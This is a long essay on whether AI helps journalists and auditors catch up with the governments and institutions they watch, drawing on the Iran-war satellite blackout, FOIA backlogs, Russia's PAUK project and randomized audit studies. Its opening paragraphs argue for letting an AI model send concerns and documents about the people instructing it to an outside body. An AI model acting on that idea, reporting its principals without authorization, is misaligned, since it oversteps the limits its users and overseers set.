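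Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle. For now, it tells Claude not to do this without authorization, because the model's judgment isn't good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it works for or refuse to continue.

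That rule is reasonable for a model that might report harmless conduct, but it helps little when the people giving the instructions are the wrongdoers. A better arrangement would let the model send its concerns and supporting documents to a body outside the chain of command, such as an audit office or a board committee, which would investigate before accusing anyone. The AI company should not have sole control of that channel, because it trains the model and could teach it to overlook the company's own misconduct while reporting that of every customer.

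## Who can obtain the data and the models

Embedded assessors see what an AI company agrees to show them, and most other investigators also depend on a supplier. The reporters who worked out what happened in the strike on the school in Minab needed commercial satellite images. Six days after the strike, their main supplier began holding back its images.

### The satellite blackout

Planet Labs, an American company, operates more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land every day. Its customers, including newsrooms, insurers and commodity traders, normally received new pictures almost immediately. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how reporters used them in the first days of the war. On March 2, CNN showed a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack. The next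 day, The New York Times published a first survey of damage to US bases around the Gulf.

Planet then tightened access three times, and in July it reversed part of the last step.

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did | Area |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Delayed new images by 96 hours | Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran |
| March 9 | Extended the delay to 14 days | Iran, nearby allied bases, Gulf states and existing conflict zones |
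| April 4 | Withheld images indefinitely, including those taken since March 9 | Iran, Gulf states and other active conflict zones in the region |
| Early July | Restored images taken since March 9 | Many places in Iran |

Planet called the first delay temporary and did not say whether the US government had asked for it, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. According to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), the second note to customers cited a danger that hostile forces would use the pictures to target allied personnel and civilians. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that on April 4 Planet told customers the government had asked every satellite imagery company to "voluntarily" withhold pictures of the conflict indefinitely. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) adds that Planet meant to continue until the conflict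 ended. Until then, it would release single images that it judged mission-critical or in the public interest. The Pentagon would not comment on whether it had made the request.

Vantor, the other large American supplier, set its own limits. It can restrict who orders new pictures, or buys old ones, of places where US or allied forces are operating or that adversaries are attacking. Vantor told CBS News that no government had required this. For a while it kept giving the press some pictures, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. Even if they were all accurate, a newspaper that relied on them could have counted Iran's losses but not America's. Planet's case-by-case releases carry the same risk.

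The security argument has some merit because a satellite picture can show where aircraft are parked and whether a missile hit its target. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem, and he guessed that embarrassment explained the restrictions beyond that. Such a delay does more to protect ships and troops, which move, than a damaged radar, which an enemy may want to hit again a month later. But Iran already had its own pictures of damaged American radars and was publishing them. As of May, CJR had found no evidence that Iranian forces had used imagery from any American company.

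*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that the restrictions also spread to Gaza and Lebanon, including areas where US forces are not officially stationed. This is hard to explain as a measure to protect American troops. Still, nobody outside the government can establish the motive, because the agencies that CJR asked declined to comment or did not reply.

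### How investigators adapted

Some newsrooms bought single images from the French company Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars for each. Many used Copernicus, the European Union's free satellite programme. Bellingcat used radar data from a Copernicus satellite to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Damage-mapping software compares radar echoes from the same spot before and after an attack, because a collapsed building reflects radar differently from a standing one. Reporters for *New Lines* used weather satellites and social media videos to trace smoke from bombed oil depots in Tehran.

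The *Washington Post* started with satellite pictures of strikes on American bases that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. Its reporters compared these with the last available Planet images and with newer, coarser ones from Copernicus. Kelevitch (2026) writes in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that they checked 109 of the 128 Iranian images against Copernicus. They counted 217 damaged structures and 11 damaged pieces of equipment at 15 US sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. The blackout had failed to keep the damage secret, but it left American reporters with a set of pictures that Iran had chosen, which did not show ten damaged structures the reporters found in older Planet images.

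The substitutes also lack detail. One pixel in an ordinary Copernicus image covers a square of ground ten metres wide, compared with half a metre or less for the best commercial satellites. A building of 40 by 20 metres fills eight pixels in the Copernicus image and 3,200 in a commercial image at half-metre resolution. Eight pixels may show that a building is gone, but they won't show the kind of hole in a roof that investigators in Minab used to judge what type of weapon had hit.

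How soon investigators get images matters as much as how detailed the images are. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checking is most important in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat says in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that his team has to word its findings more cautiously until it can see recent images. Some investigations never start without routine images. Bellingcat noticed ships smuggling stolen grain in Planet's daily images, and journalists without such images wouldn't know which ships to buy pictures of.

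In July, Planet restored about 250,000 images, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026) reports that they cover nearly 800 places in Iran. BBC analysts studied two areas, Isfahan and Bushehr, and found wrecked hangars, shipyards and ammunition stores. The oldest pictures were almost four months old when Planet restored them. That delay is acceptable for a court or a historian but too long for a voter who wants to judge a war while it is going on.

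By late November Planet had restored only part of its Middle East imagery, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors had quickly offered pictures of the same places. If he is right, the restrictions hindered journalists and aid groups more than they hindered America's adversaries.

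Governments that can't rely on American satellite imagery are acquiring satellites. Kelevitch counts five Pakistani launches in 16 months and five radar satellites operated by a company in the United Arab Emirates. These countries still depend on foreign manufacturers or launch sites, and Kelevitch reports that European export controls delayed imagery of the Gulf of Oman in July after a diplomatic request from Washington. Bill Greer, a former manager at the company that became Vantor, co-founded the nonprofit Common Space to launch a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups. Common Space still needs funding and a country outside US control. Free imagery is also at risk, because the Trump administration has defunded the next satellite in NASA's Landsat programme.

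### Waiting for public records

People who want public records usually have to get them from the institution they are scrutinizing. The US Freedom of Information Act gives federal agencies 20 working days to answer a request. According to the Justice Department's summary of the agencies' reports, they received about 1.5 million requests in the 2024 fiscal year, a record, and about 267,000 were overdue at the end of the year, a third more than a year before. Agencies can answer simple requests quickly, such as those from people who want their own immigration files, but a request for ten years of emails about a contract can take years. The agency may also withhold material under any of the law's nine exemptions. A requester who disagrees can appeal and then sue, if she can afford a lawyer.

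A language model can draft a records request in seconds and an appeal in a few minutes. This helps each requester, but the added requests may lengthen the wait for everyone. Suppose an agency receives and answers 1,000 requests a month. If easier drafting raises the number it receives by 10 percent and it still answers 1,000, the backlog grows by 100 a month, or 1,200 after a year. The agency could use AI to find and redact records faster, but its managers decide whether to buy that software, and they have little reason to speed up responses if the agency has something to hide.

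### Cheap models and restricted ones

Outsiders have gained more from the market in models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 750-fold fall was much faster than Epoch's average.

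For a single investigation, though, further price cuts soon make little difference. Suppose a model can read the county's 40,000 pages for $400, and lawyers, site visits and reporters' time cost $20,000. A 13-fold fall in price would cut the $400 to about $31 and make the whole investigation less than 2 percent cheaper. Computing makes up most of the cost of reading an entire country's messages, so an agency that wants to do that may gain more from the next price cut than the newspaper does.

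Developers restrict who can use some of the newest models. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to any customer and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable's safeguards don't hinder a reporter who is sorting invoices, but they could block one who is reverse-engineering government spyware, and a newsroom might not qualify for Mythos.

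Governments also get some models earlier or in a different form. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements cover research and testing, so officials learn early what a model can do, but the police don't get a new tool. Claude Gov, which Anthropic introduced in June 2025 for US national security agencies, is closer to such a tool. Anthropic built it to refuse less often when it works with classified material.

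Open-weight models limit the advantage this gives. The best of them are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest public models. But nobody can withdraw a model that a newsroom has already downloaded, whereas Bellingcat lost its best geolocation tool when OpenAI retired it. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so a small newsroom must rent computing power or use a smaller local model.

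### Money, skill and language

At current prices, a newsroom is more likely to run short of people than of computing power. CNTI found that investigations using AI require journalists to work with people from other fields, and that many newsrooms lack the technical expertise to use the tools responsibly. Its review also called for large surveys and for research on how poorly funded local newsrooms adopt AI or get left out.

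*Journalism in the AI Era* (2025), a Thomson Reuters Foundation report, surveyed more than 200 journalists in over 70 developing and emerging countries. About 82 percent used AI in their work, but only 13 percent reported that their workplace had an official AI policy. The sample was small, and journalists interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. Still, the results suggest that access to a chatbot is no longer the main difference between newsrooms in rich and poor countries. Reporters in poorer countries may still lack a colleague who can build a searchable archive, or a lawyer who can defend what they find in it.

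Cost also depends on language, because companies charge for each fragment of text a model processes, and models break some languages into many more fragments than others. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues showed in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that the same text could take up to 15 times as many fragments in one language as in another. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, and falling prices make the remaining difference more affordable. Errors are a more serious problem, because a small newsroom has to find them by reading the originals, which is the work it had hoped to avoid. CNTI warns that these differences between languages may reinforce the existing hierarchy among the world's newsrooms.

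Many watchdogs that are short of money accept donated software. Everlaw, whose legal search platform the *Miami Herald* used for the Epstein files, announced in September 2026 that more than 50 newsrooms and journalists' organizations were in its programme of free and discounted access and had used the platform in more than 175 investigations. Since 2017 Everlaw has given away technology it values at over $8 million through the programme and supported more than 1,000 cases, most of them for legal aid groups and other nonprofits. That averages about $8,000 a case, which is a lot of money for a local paper.

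Everlaw's paying customers include all 50 state attorneys general, leading federal agencies and large corporations. Reporters who use its software may therefore be investigating the institutions that fund it. Nothing suggests that the company has interfered with a story, but a company that gives newsrooms free software can withdraw it while they still depend on it, as Meta did with CrowdTangle. A newsroom can protect itself by keeping its documents and notes in a form that other software can open.

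Expensive evidence can also raise the standard that poorer groups have to meet. Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, told CJR that powerful people increasingly require commercial satellite imagery before they will believe an account of harm. A local group with twenty good witnesses but no satellite images may therefore find it harder to persuade a foreign ministry than it would have before such images were common.

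### Permission to look

The US government restricted the satellite pictures without using its legal power to do so. Since 1992, every American company that photographs the Earth from space has needed a federal licence that lets the government order it to withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used this power, known as shutter control. An order would go to a satellite company, not a publisher, so a newspaper would struggle to challenge it as a violation of press freedom. A 2020 revision promised that any restriction would apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary", but this limit does not cover requests for companies to withhold images voluntarily.

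Companies have commercial reasons to agree to such requests, because the US government is their largest customer. The government can also buy what it wants to keep from others. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announces that Germany's civil authorities will have exclusive use of some satellite capacity. The authorities' purposes are harmless, but no newsroom could afford the same arrangement.

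Laws that protect privacy can also favour the state. Clearview AI built a face recognition gallery from billions of online pictures. Under a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, it may not sell access to most private companies and individuals in the United States, but it can still sell to police in most of the country. The restriction protects people from stalkers, but it also prevents protesters from identifying police officers with the same gallery that police can use to identify them.

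Journalists have some legal advantages. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that a radio host could not be punished for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. American prosecutors, by contrast, often can't use evidence that the police obtained illegally. Journalists' legal protections are of little use where a government can jail reporters at will. During the war, Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. In Venezuela, according to CNTI, news presenters have used AI avatars to hide their identities.

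### The Russian assistant that never arrived

Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) tried and failed to gain more from AI than those who watch it, although the evidence so far suggests that a security service with secret databases and a large budget should have that advantage. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes a system called PAUK, Russian for "spider", that Micord, a technology company in Kazan, was building for the FSB's Second Service. Earlier investigations had linked that unit to the surveillance of opposition figures and activists.

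PAUK was supposed to help officers who monitor the media and write daily briefings for the FSB's leaders. A program would collect reports from chosen websites and Telegram channels, and officers would rate and edit them. A closed part of the system would add scans, internal summaries and other restricted material. Officers could ask a chatbot about a person or an event, and its answers could include the person's full name, date of birth, phone number and license plate. The FSB planned for 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later.

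Micord stopped work in the autumn of 2025 without delivering a working system. That December, hackers broke into the company and passed its files to a rights group, which gave them to the Russian investigative outlet IStories.

The plan used ordinary parts, including Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, and LlamaIndex, a free American toolkit for connecting models to documents. Any newsroom could have downloaded both. The FSB's advantage was its restricted records, but combining those with a chatbot for hundreds of users under secrecy rules is harder than loading one leak onto one laptop. Feoktistov and Koroleva do not say why the project failed, and the FSB may have other systems or hire a better contractor. The case shows that money and secret data don't guarantee a working tool, but it is not evidence that the FSB is bad at surveillance.

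The leak also showed how much the FSB relied on the people it was watching. IStories analysed nearly 5,000 items from the briefings that Micord had received for training and testing. More than 550 came from independent Russian outlets. In the first half of 2025, one item in six came from Activatica, which covers civic activism and repression. When such a site reports on a protest over an ambulance station, it informs the public and the security service, and a better search tool would make its report more useful to both.

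### When one find is enough

A small team can sometimes manage with a much worse tool than a large state because it is doing an easier task. Suppose ten documents in a leak each prove that a minister took bribes, and a reporter's software has a 30 percent chance of finding any given one. If the chances are independent, the probability that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^10

or about 97 percent. Now suppose that a security service wants to identify all ten members of an underground group, and its software also has a 30 percent chance of finding each. The probability of finding all ten is 0.3^10, about six in a million. To reach 97 percent, it would need software that found each member 99.7 percent of the time.

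The reporter's advantage comes from having an easier task, but governments have easy tasks too. A service that only wants to frighten activists can arrest whichever three of the ten it finds, and it need not be right about all of them. The observers in Maine stopped or cut back their filming after threats involving a database that, according to the government, did not exist. Secret police can act on a guess, but a reporter has to prove what she publishes. That is hard when she wants to show that a ministry never warned anyone about a danger, because she would need to find every relevant document.

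### Absolute and relative gains

AI can help watchdogs in absolute terms, by letting them do more than before, or in relative terms, by letting them gain on the institutions they watch. A newspaper that could read 1,000 pages a month and can now read 20,000 has made a large absolute gain. But if the ministry it covers went from one million pages a month to 50 million over the same period, the newspaper's capacity has fallen from 1/1,000 of the ministry's to 1/2,500.

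This decline doesn't matter in the county road case. The newspaper needs to find a certificate that predates the asphalt, and it is just as likely to find one even if the tax office becomes fifty times better at catching evaders. Many of the successes with published records are like this, because the institution has already released the evidence and can't easily take it back. In such cases, Karpathy's argument that society can now read the state holds as long as society gets better at reading the records, even if the state's own abilities improve faster.

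AI can leave investigators worse off if it helps the institution block the investigation more than it helps them. Suppose a newspaper has a 50 percent chance of getting a ministry's documents from an insider and a 20 percent chance of finding the decisive page in them, for an overall chance of 10 percent. AI raises the chance of finding the page to 80 percent. But the ministry also runs AI over its access logs and staff emails to detect leakers, which frightens employees and lowers the chance of a leak to 10 percent. The newspaper's overall chance falls to 8 percent, even though it is now four times as likely to find the page if it gets the documents. A test of newsroom tools on documents that reporters already have would measure the improvement in search but not the drop in leaks.

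## Whether exposure changes behaviour

A newspaper that finds and publishes decisive evidence has achieved little if the officials carry on as before. Economists and political scientists have tested whether officials change their conduct under scrutiny. Most of these studies did not involve AI, but they are still a useful guide because an official who expects auditors probably cares more about what they can do to him than about whether they used AI to choose his town.

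The best studies randomly select whom to audit, inform or film, because simply comparing audited places with unaudited ones would be misleading. Auditors tend to go where they already suspect corruption, so a town with many audits may look more corrupt than a town with none, even if the audits work.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan, and normally had a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages and had them told, before construction began, that they were certain to be audited and that the auditors would read the findings aloud at an open village meeting.

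To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and work out how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He used these figures to estimate each road's cost, then subtracted that from the amount the village reported to find the missing money. Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also built four short test roads to measure losses without theft.

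In villages with the usual 4 percent chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of the spending on the road was missing. In villages that expected an audit, 19.2 percent was. This difference of 8.5 points just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but when Olken included culverts and other small works, it rose to 9.1 points and was significant. One analysis of the roads alone put it at 4.8 points, which could be chance. His summary, a fall of about eight points, seems fair. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than the others, so the fall seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from the audits themselves.

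Still, almost a fifth of the money went missing even though the chance of an audit had risen 25-fold. An audit is only one step towards holding an official accountable for theft. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt for cement. These problems are suspicious but don't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The threat of an audit worked best on village heads who faced an election within two years. Olken estimated that missing spending in their villages fell to about 6 percent.

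He also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but missing spending did not measurably fall overall. The invitations reduced the theft of wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but not of materials, which made up about three quarters of the cost. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village leaders otherwise steered them towards their own supporters.

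Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in their own *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined this experiment and found that the invitations and forms cut missing spending substantially where no audit was coming but had no effect where one was certain. The average had hidden this large difference. The villagers may have left the checking to the auditors. If so, a government that announces an automatic auditor could lose some of the scrutiny its citizens had been providing.

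### Brazilian audits at the ballot box

Brazil's audit lottery, which supplied Ash and colleagues with their data on corruption, also created a natural experiment on voters. Some towns were audited before the local elections of October 2004 and others afterwards, so only voters in the first group could know the audit findings when they voted. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared the election results of 373 mayors who were eligible for another term.

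On average, the early audits lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, too small a drop to distinguish from chance in this sample. But that average combined mayors the audits helped with mayors they hurt. About 53 percent of mayors with a clean report won another term, compared with about 20 percent of those with three violations. Among mayors audited after the election, the re-election rate stayed near 40 percent at almost every level of corruption.

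In the researchers' preferred estimate, each additional violation lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points. That estimate leaves out 11 extremely corrupt towns and is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. With those towns included, the drop shrinks to 3.8 points and could be due to chance, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Local radio made voters' reactions stronger. In a town with one station, a report of two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Stations were not randomly distributed across towns, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in education, urbanization and political competition.

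Voters may also know about corruption and put up with it. For example, they may forgive a mayor for overpaying a builder if they got a new clinic. *Reelecting Corrupt Incumbents in Exchange for Public Goods* found that the effect of corruption on re-election in Brazil disappears as public spending rises.

### Telling voters one at a time

The most thorough test of voter information had a discouraging result. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments run by separate teams in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. A seventh, in India, was not completed. Within two months before an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters accurate, nonpartisan information about their politicians by flyer, text message or video. In Mexico the information was about misuse of municipal money, and in Benin it was about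 how active legislators had been. The teams agreed in advance how to combine the results and promised to publish whatever they found, so they could not report only the successes.

The combined data covered 24,007 observations. News that was worse than voters had expected raised support for the incumbent rather than lowering it, by 0.36 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.80 to 3.51). Good news raised support by 0.62 points. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The experiments were large enough to detect a change of about five percentage points, but they could have missed a smaller one that would decide a close election.

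The voters were unmoved even though the information was new to them. Their earlier beliefs about the politicians had almost no correlation with the politicians' records, but on average the information did not change what they thought of a politician's honesty or effort.

The Brazilian study found no clear average effect either, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. They differ on whether surprising news matters more, since Dunning and colleagues found no larger effect when the information was further from what voters had believed. The way the news spread is probably the best explanation. In 2004, Brazilian candidates used the audit reports against each other. In Viçosa, a small town in Alagoas, the challenger showed the mayor's report on a large screen in the town centre and won by 200 votes. Everyone who heard about an audit on the radio also knew that their neighbours had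 heard it, whereas most voters in the later experiments got their information privately.

Three of the teams also gave out the information in public. This had a large effect when the news was good, mostly because of one study, but not when it was bad. The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. If it is right, a chatbot that gives each voter a personal report on the mayor will work more like the flyers than the radio.

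### What mayors did after an audit

By 2015 the audit lottery had picked many Brazilian towns more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared towns having their first audit with towns that had been audited before, a difference due to chance. Auditors found about 8 percent less corruption in the towns with an earlier audit. An earlier audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 percent more likely. The 2018 journal version reports the same two figures.

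Audits also affected towns that the auditors had not visited. Where local media could report the news, each additional audited neighbour reduced a town's corruption by 7.5 percent. Mayors can't tell how many audit lotteries the government will hold during their term, so they seem to judge the risk from what happens to them and nearby mayors. In 2010, according to an activist's blog, the mayor of São Bento left in a small plane after the radio announced the arrest of a neighbouring mayor.

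Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model of mayors' choices to separate the possible causes of the fall in corruption, and attributed 72 percent of it to fear of legal trouble. Lost votes explained much less. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, but mayors certainly faced more legal risk than before. Fewer than 50 were convicted of misconduct in 2004, compared with more than 400 in 2009.

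A fall of 8 percent is modest, and smaller than the fall of about 30 percent in Olken's villages. The Javanese officials knew an audit was coming, while the Brazilian mayors had only been audited in the past. But the Brazilian effect lasted into later audits, whereas in Puerto Rico, as Avis and colleagues note, audits published just before an election reduced corruption only briefly. They point out that politicians there could anticipate their audits, which supports Ash and colleagues' wish to keep some audits random.

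### Whether the next election keeps mayors honest

Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so second-term mayors cannot seek re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that first-term mayors were less corrupt than second-term mayors. The gap was nine percentage points in towns without local media, but small in towns with local media or public prosecutors. This may be because reporters and prosecutors restrain even second-term mayors.

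Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, revisited this result by using OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract the corruption findings from 2,197 audit reports. The reports ran to about 185,000 pages, more than any earlier team had coded by hand. GPT-4's figures for the share of audited money affected by corruption had correlations of 0.44 to 0.47 with those of human coders, slightly lower than the correlations of 0.48 to 0.71 between the human datasets.

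Over the longer record, re-election incentives still reduced corruption overall, but by less than originally found, and the result was statistically significant on only one of three measures. The effect was almost zero between 2005 and 2012 and large again from 2013 to 2015. This may be partly because prosecution became more likely for mayors elected in 2004 and 2008, then less likely for those elected in 2012. When every mayor risks prosecution, the prospect of re-election adds little deterrence. The study shows that a language model can help researchers test theories about scrutiny, but the model read the reports years later, so it could not have influenced the mayors.

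### Cameras on police officers

Many American campaigners and police chiefs hoped that body cameras would make both officers and civilians behave better. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) tested this with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. The researchers randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of them and followed both groups for at least seven months.

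Officers with cameras reported 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year than those without. The standard error was 87, so the true effect could range from about 100 fewer to 245 more. Civilian complaints did not fall measurably either, and the cameras had no clear effect on arrests for disorderly conduct or on court outcomes. The court results are the least certain because the researchers could follow only the original charges.

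The cameras may have influenced officers who weren't wearing one, since about a third of calls brought officers from both groups. But use of force and complaints against officers didn't change noticeably in either group after the cameras arrived. Officers may also have already been used to being filmed by bystanders' phones and security cameras. Yokum and colleagues looked separately at the use of force at night, when fewer of those cameras would be recording, and again found no effect. Their data came from official records, which would not show a fall in unreported force.

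These results provide little evidence about whether filming immigration agents changes how they behave. The trial tested an extra camera that belonged to the police and sent its footage to a police database, whereas a bystander owns her recording and can publish it the same day. Washington's officers were also ordinary uniformed police rather than masked, anonymous agents, so the trial can't show whether removing masks or requiring identification numbers would reduce violence.

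A camera can also be valuable without changing the behaviour it records. Filming did not prevent the shooting of Renee Good, but the videos made it much harder for officials to maintain that she had run the agent over.

### When a newspaper closes

Researchers can't close newspapers at random, but they can study the many American papers that have closed. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), by the finance scholars Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy, examined local governments' borrowing costs after such closures. Interest rates rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, adding about $650,000 to the cost of an average bond issue. Government wages and deficits also tended to rise.

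Lenders apparently charge more when nobody local is watching how officials spend the money. Newspapers tend to close in places with weak economies, where lending is riskier anyway, but according to the study, local economic conditions did not explain the higher interest rates. The study doesn't show how much corruption the newspapers had prevented, because interest rates reflect lenders' fears as well as officials' conduct.

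It suggests that routine coverage can save the public more than it costs. A $650,000 saving on one bond issue would cover several reporters' salaries for a year, though the newspaper receives none of it. A model that reads council minutes could supply some of that coverage cheaply, but it may not reassure lenders or worry officials as much as a reporter who knows the people at the town hall.

### Why exposure works in some places

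The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether officials risked punishment by courts or voters. Brazilian mayors faced prosecution, and the Javanese village heads who stole least were those about to face an election. A better search tool may therefore have little effect in a country where courts don't convict and elections aren't competitive.

To be deterred, officials also have to believe that somebody will catch them. In 2009, the Brazilian comptroller's office told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. According to Avis and colleagues, this warning reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20 percent. An AI system that secretly reads a ministry's invoices may catch thieves, but it can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Announcing the system would probably deter more people, and keeping its rules secret would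 probably make it harder to evade.

Voters can punish wrongdoing only if the news is new to them and concerns somebody they can vote out. In one of the Ugandan experiments, text messages about irregularities in the budget affected votes for district councillors but not for district chairpersons. Voters can do even less with a finding that "the ministry" wasted money, because it doesn't name anyone they can vote out. In Brazil, voters punished mayors mainly for being more corrupt than they had assumed. If AI found two violations in every town hall, voters might come to regard two as normal, and a report that would have ended a mayor's career in 2004 might change few votes. Publishing how each town compares with similar ones could help, although Dunning and colleagues gave voters comparisons of this kind and still found no average effect.

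The people who receive a finding must also be able to use it. The Javanese villagers could dispute their own wages at a meeting, but few could tell how many truckloads of rock lay under the road. An audience with expertise and legal powers, such as a procurement court, can use much more technical findings than voters can.

### Misconduct that moves

Officials can respond to scrutiny by cheating in ways nobody is checking. Olken's auditors examined receipts and roads but not who got the jobs. In the audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30 percent of households had such work. Olken considers nepotism a likelier explanation than a preference for reliable workers, though he doesn't claim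 to have proved it. People with many other social ties gained no similar advantage, and relatives of village officials tended to get the better-paid jobs.

The theft was also concentrated where it was hardest to check. Anyone can ask a supplier what a truckload of gravel costs, and the villages reported prices close to market rates even where they expected no audit. They overstated the quantities instead. More than a quarter of the money was missing, but a program that looks for inflated unit prices would have found almost nothing wrong in these accounts.

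Scrutiny can even push officials towards a worse procedure. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found in *Distortion by Audit* (2017) that after audits, public buyers in Chile held fewer auctions and awarded more contracts directly. Auctions have many formal steps, so the auditors' checklist included more ways for them to fail. Buyers who had broken no law could protect themselves by avoiding auctions, even though auctions are more competitive.

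AI could reduce or worsen the problem of officials hiding misconduct from auditors. It can check far more of an official's activity than a team with a checklist, which makes misconduct harder to hide, but officials can also keep misconduct out of the records it checks. A fall in alerts could therefore mean that officials have become more honest or that they have learned what the software checks. To tell the difference, auditors would have to keep inspecting some work physically, for example by digging up roads.

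### More findings, the same number of prosecutors

Suppose that 1,000 officials in a country take bribes each year. Auditors send 100 cases to the anti-corruption prosecutor, who has enough staff for exactly 100, and 80 percent of the accusations are correct. If every correct case leads to punishment, a corrupt official's chance of being punished is

P = min(F, K) × q / N

where F is the number of cases referred, K is the number the prosecutor can handle, q is the share of handled cases that are correct, N is the number of corrupt officials, and min means the smaller of the two numbers. Here P is 100 × 0.8 / 1,000, or 8 percent.

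The auditors then adopt an AI system and refer 300 cases a year, with the same accuracy as before. The prosecutor still handles 100, so P remains 8 percent. The other 200 join a queue, which after three years holds 600 cases, or six years' work. Meanwhile, witnesses forget, documents disappear and legal deadlines pass. If only 40 percent of the system's accusations are correct, the prosecutor spends most of her time on innocent people and P falls to 4 percent, which halves deterrence even though the auditors refer three times as many cases.

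She can do better by ranking the cases and taking only the strongest. If 95 of the 100 she picks are correct, P rises to 9.5 percent. Without more capacity, P can't exceed K/N, or 10 percent, however accurate the software becomes. She could also pick the largest thefts and recover much more money with the same staff. But a prosecutor who has 300 good cases and time for 100 must drop 200 of them, so she can protect friends and give a respectable reason for each case she drops.

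Something like this has already happened on a small scale in Brazil, where officials could not keep up with Rosie's findings or ALICE's alerts. Newspapers face a similar limit. A paper that can run one long investigation a week gets better stories from 30 leads than from ten, but it still runs only one.

Some remedies don't require a prosecutor. A buyer can correct a tender notice in an afternoon, and a politician can repay the cost of a lunch the day a reporter asks about it. AI will probably have its quickest effects in cases like these. It can also make legal punishment more likely by helping investigators trace payments or assemble evidence, but it can't replace a judge, and a defendant's lawyers can use the same tools to file more motions. A government that wants AI audits to deter corruption may therefore get more from hiring prosecutors than from improving the software. In the model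 of Avis and colleagues, raising the legal costs of corruption by 10 percent reduces corruption by about 9.8 percent.

There is much less direct evidence about AI than about audits. Ash and colleagues simulated better-targeted audits but didn't carry them out. The Times counted the articles its Epstein tool contributed to but didn't measure what happened to the people in them. Menezes's estimate of the improper spending ALICE prevented comes closest to measuring a consequence, but money saved on one tender doesn't show that the buyer behaved better on the next. None of these evaluations compared officials who expected an AI system to check them with similar officials who did not.

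Brazil's comptroller could run that comparison with the tools it already has. It could choose several hundred public buyers at random and warn half of them that ALICE will check every purchase and that auditors will follow up the alerts. A year later, inspectors would examine a sample of both groups' purchases. They would also have to look for things that ALICE doesn't check, such as jobs for relatives, because otherwise a buyer who had only changed his methods would count as a success.

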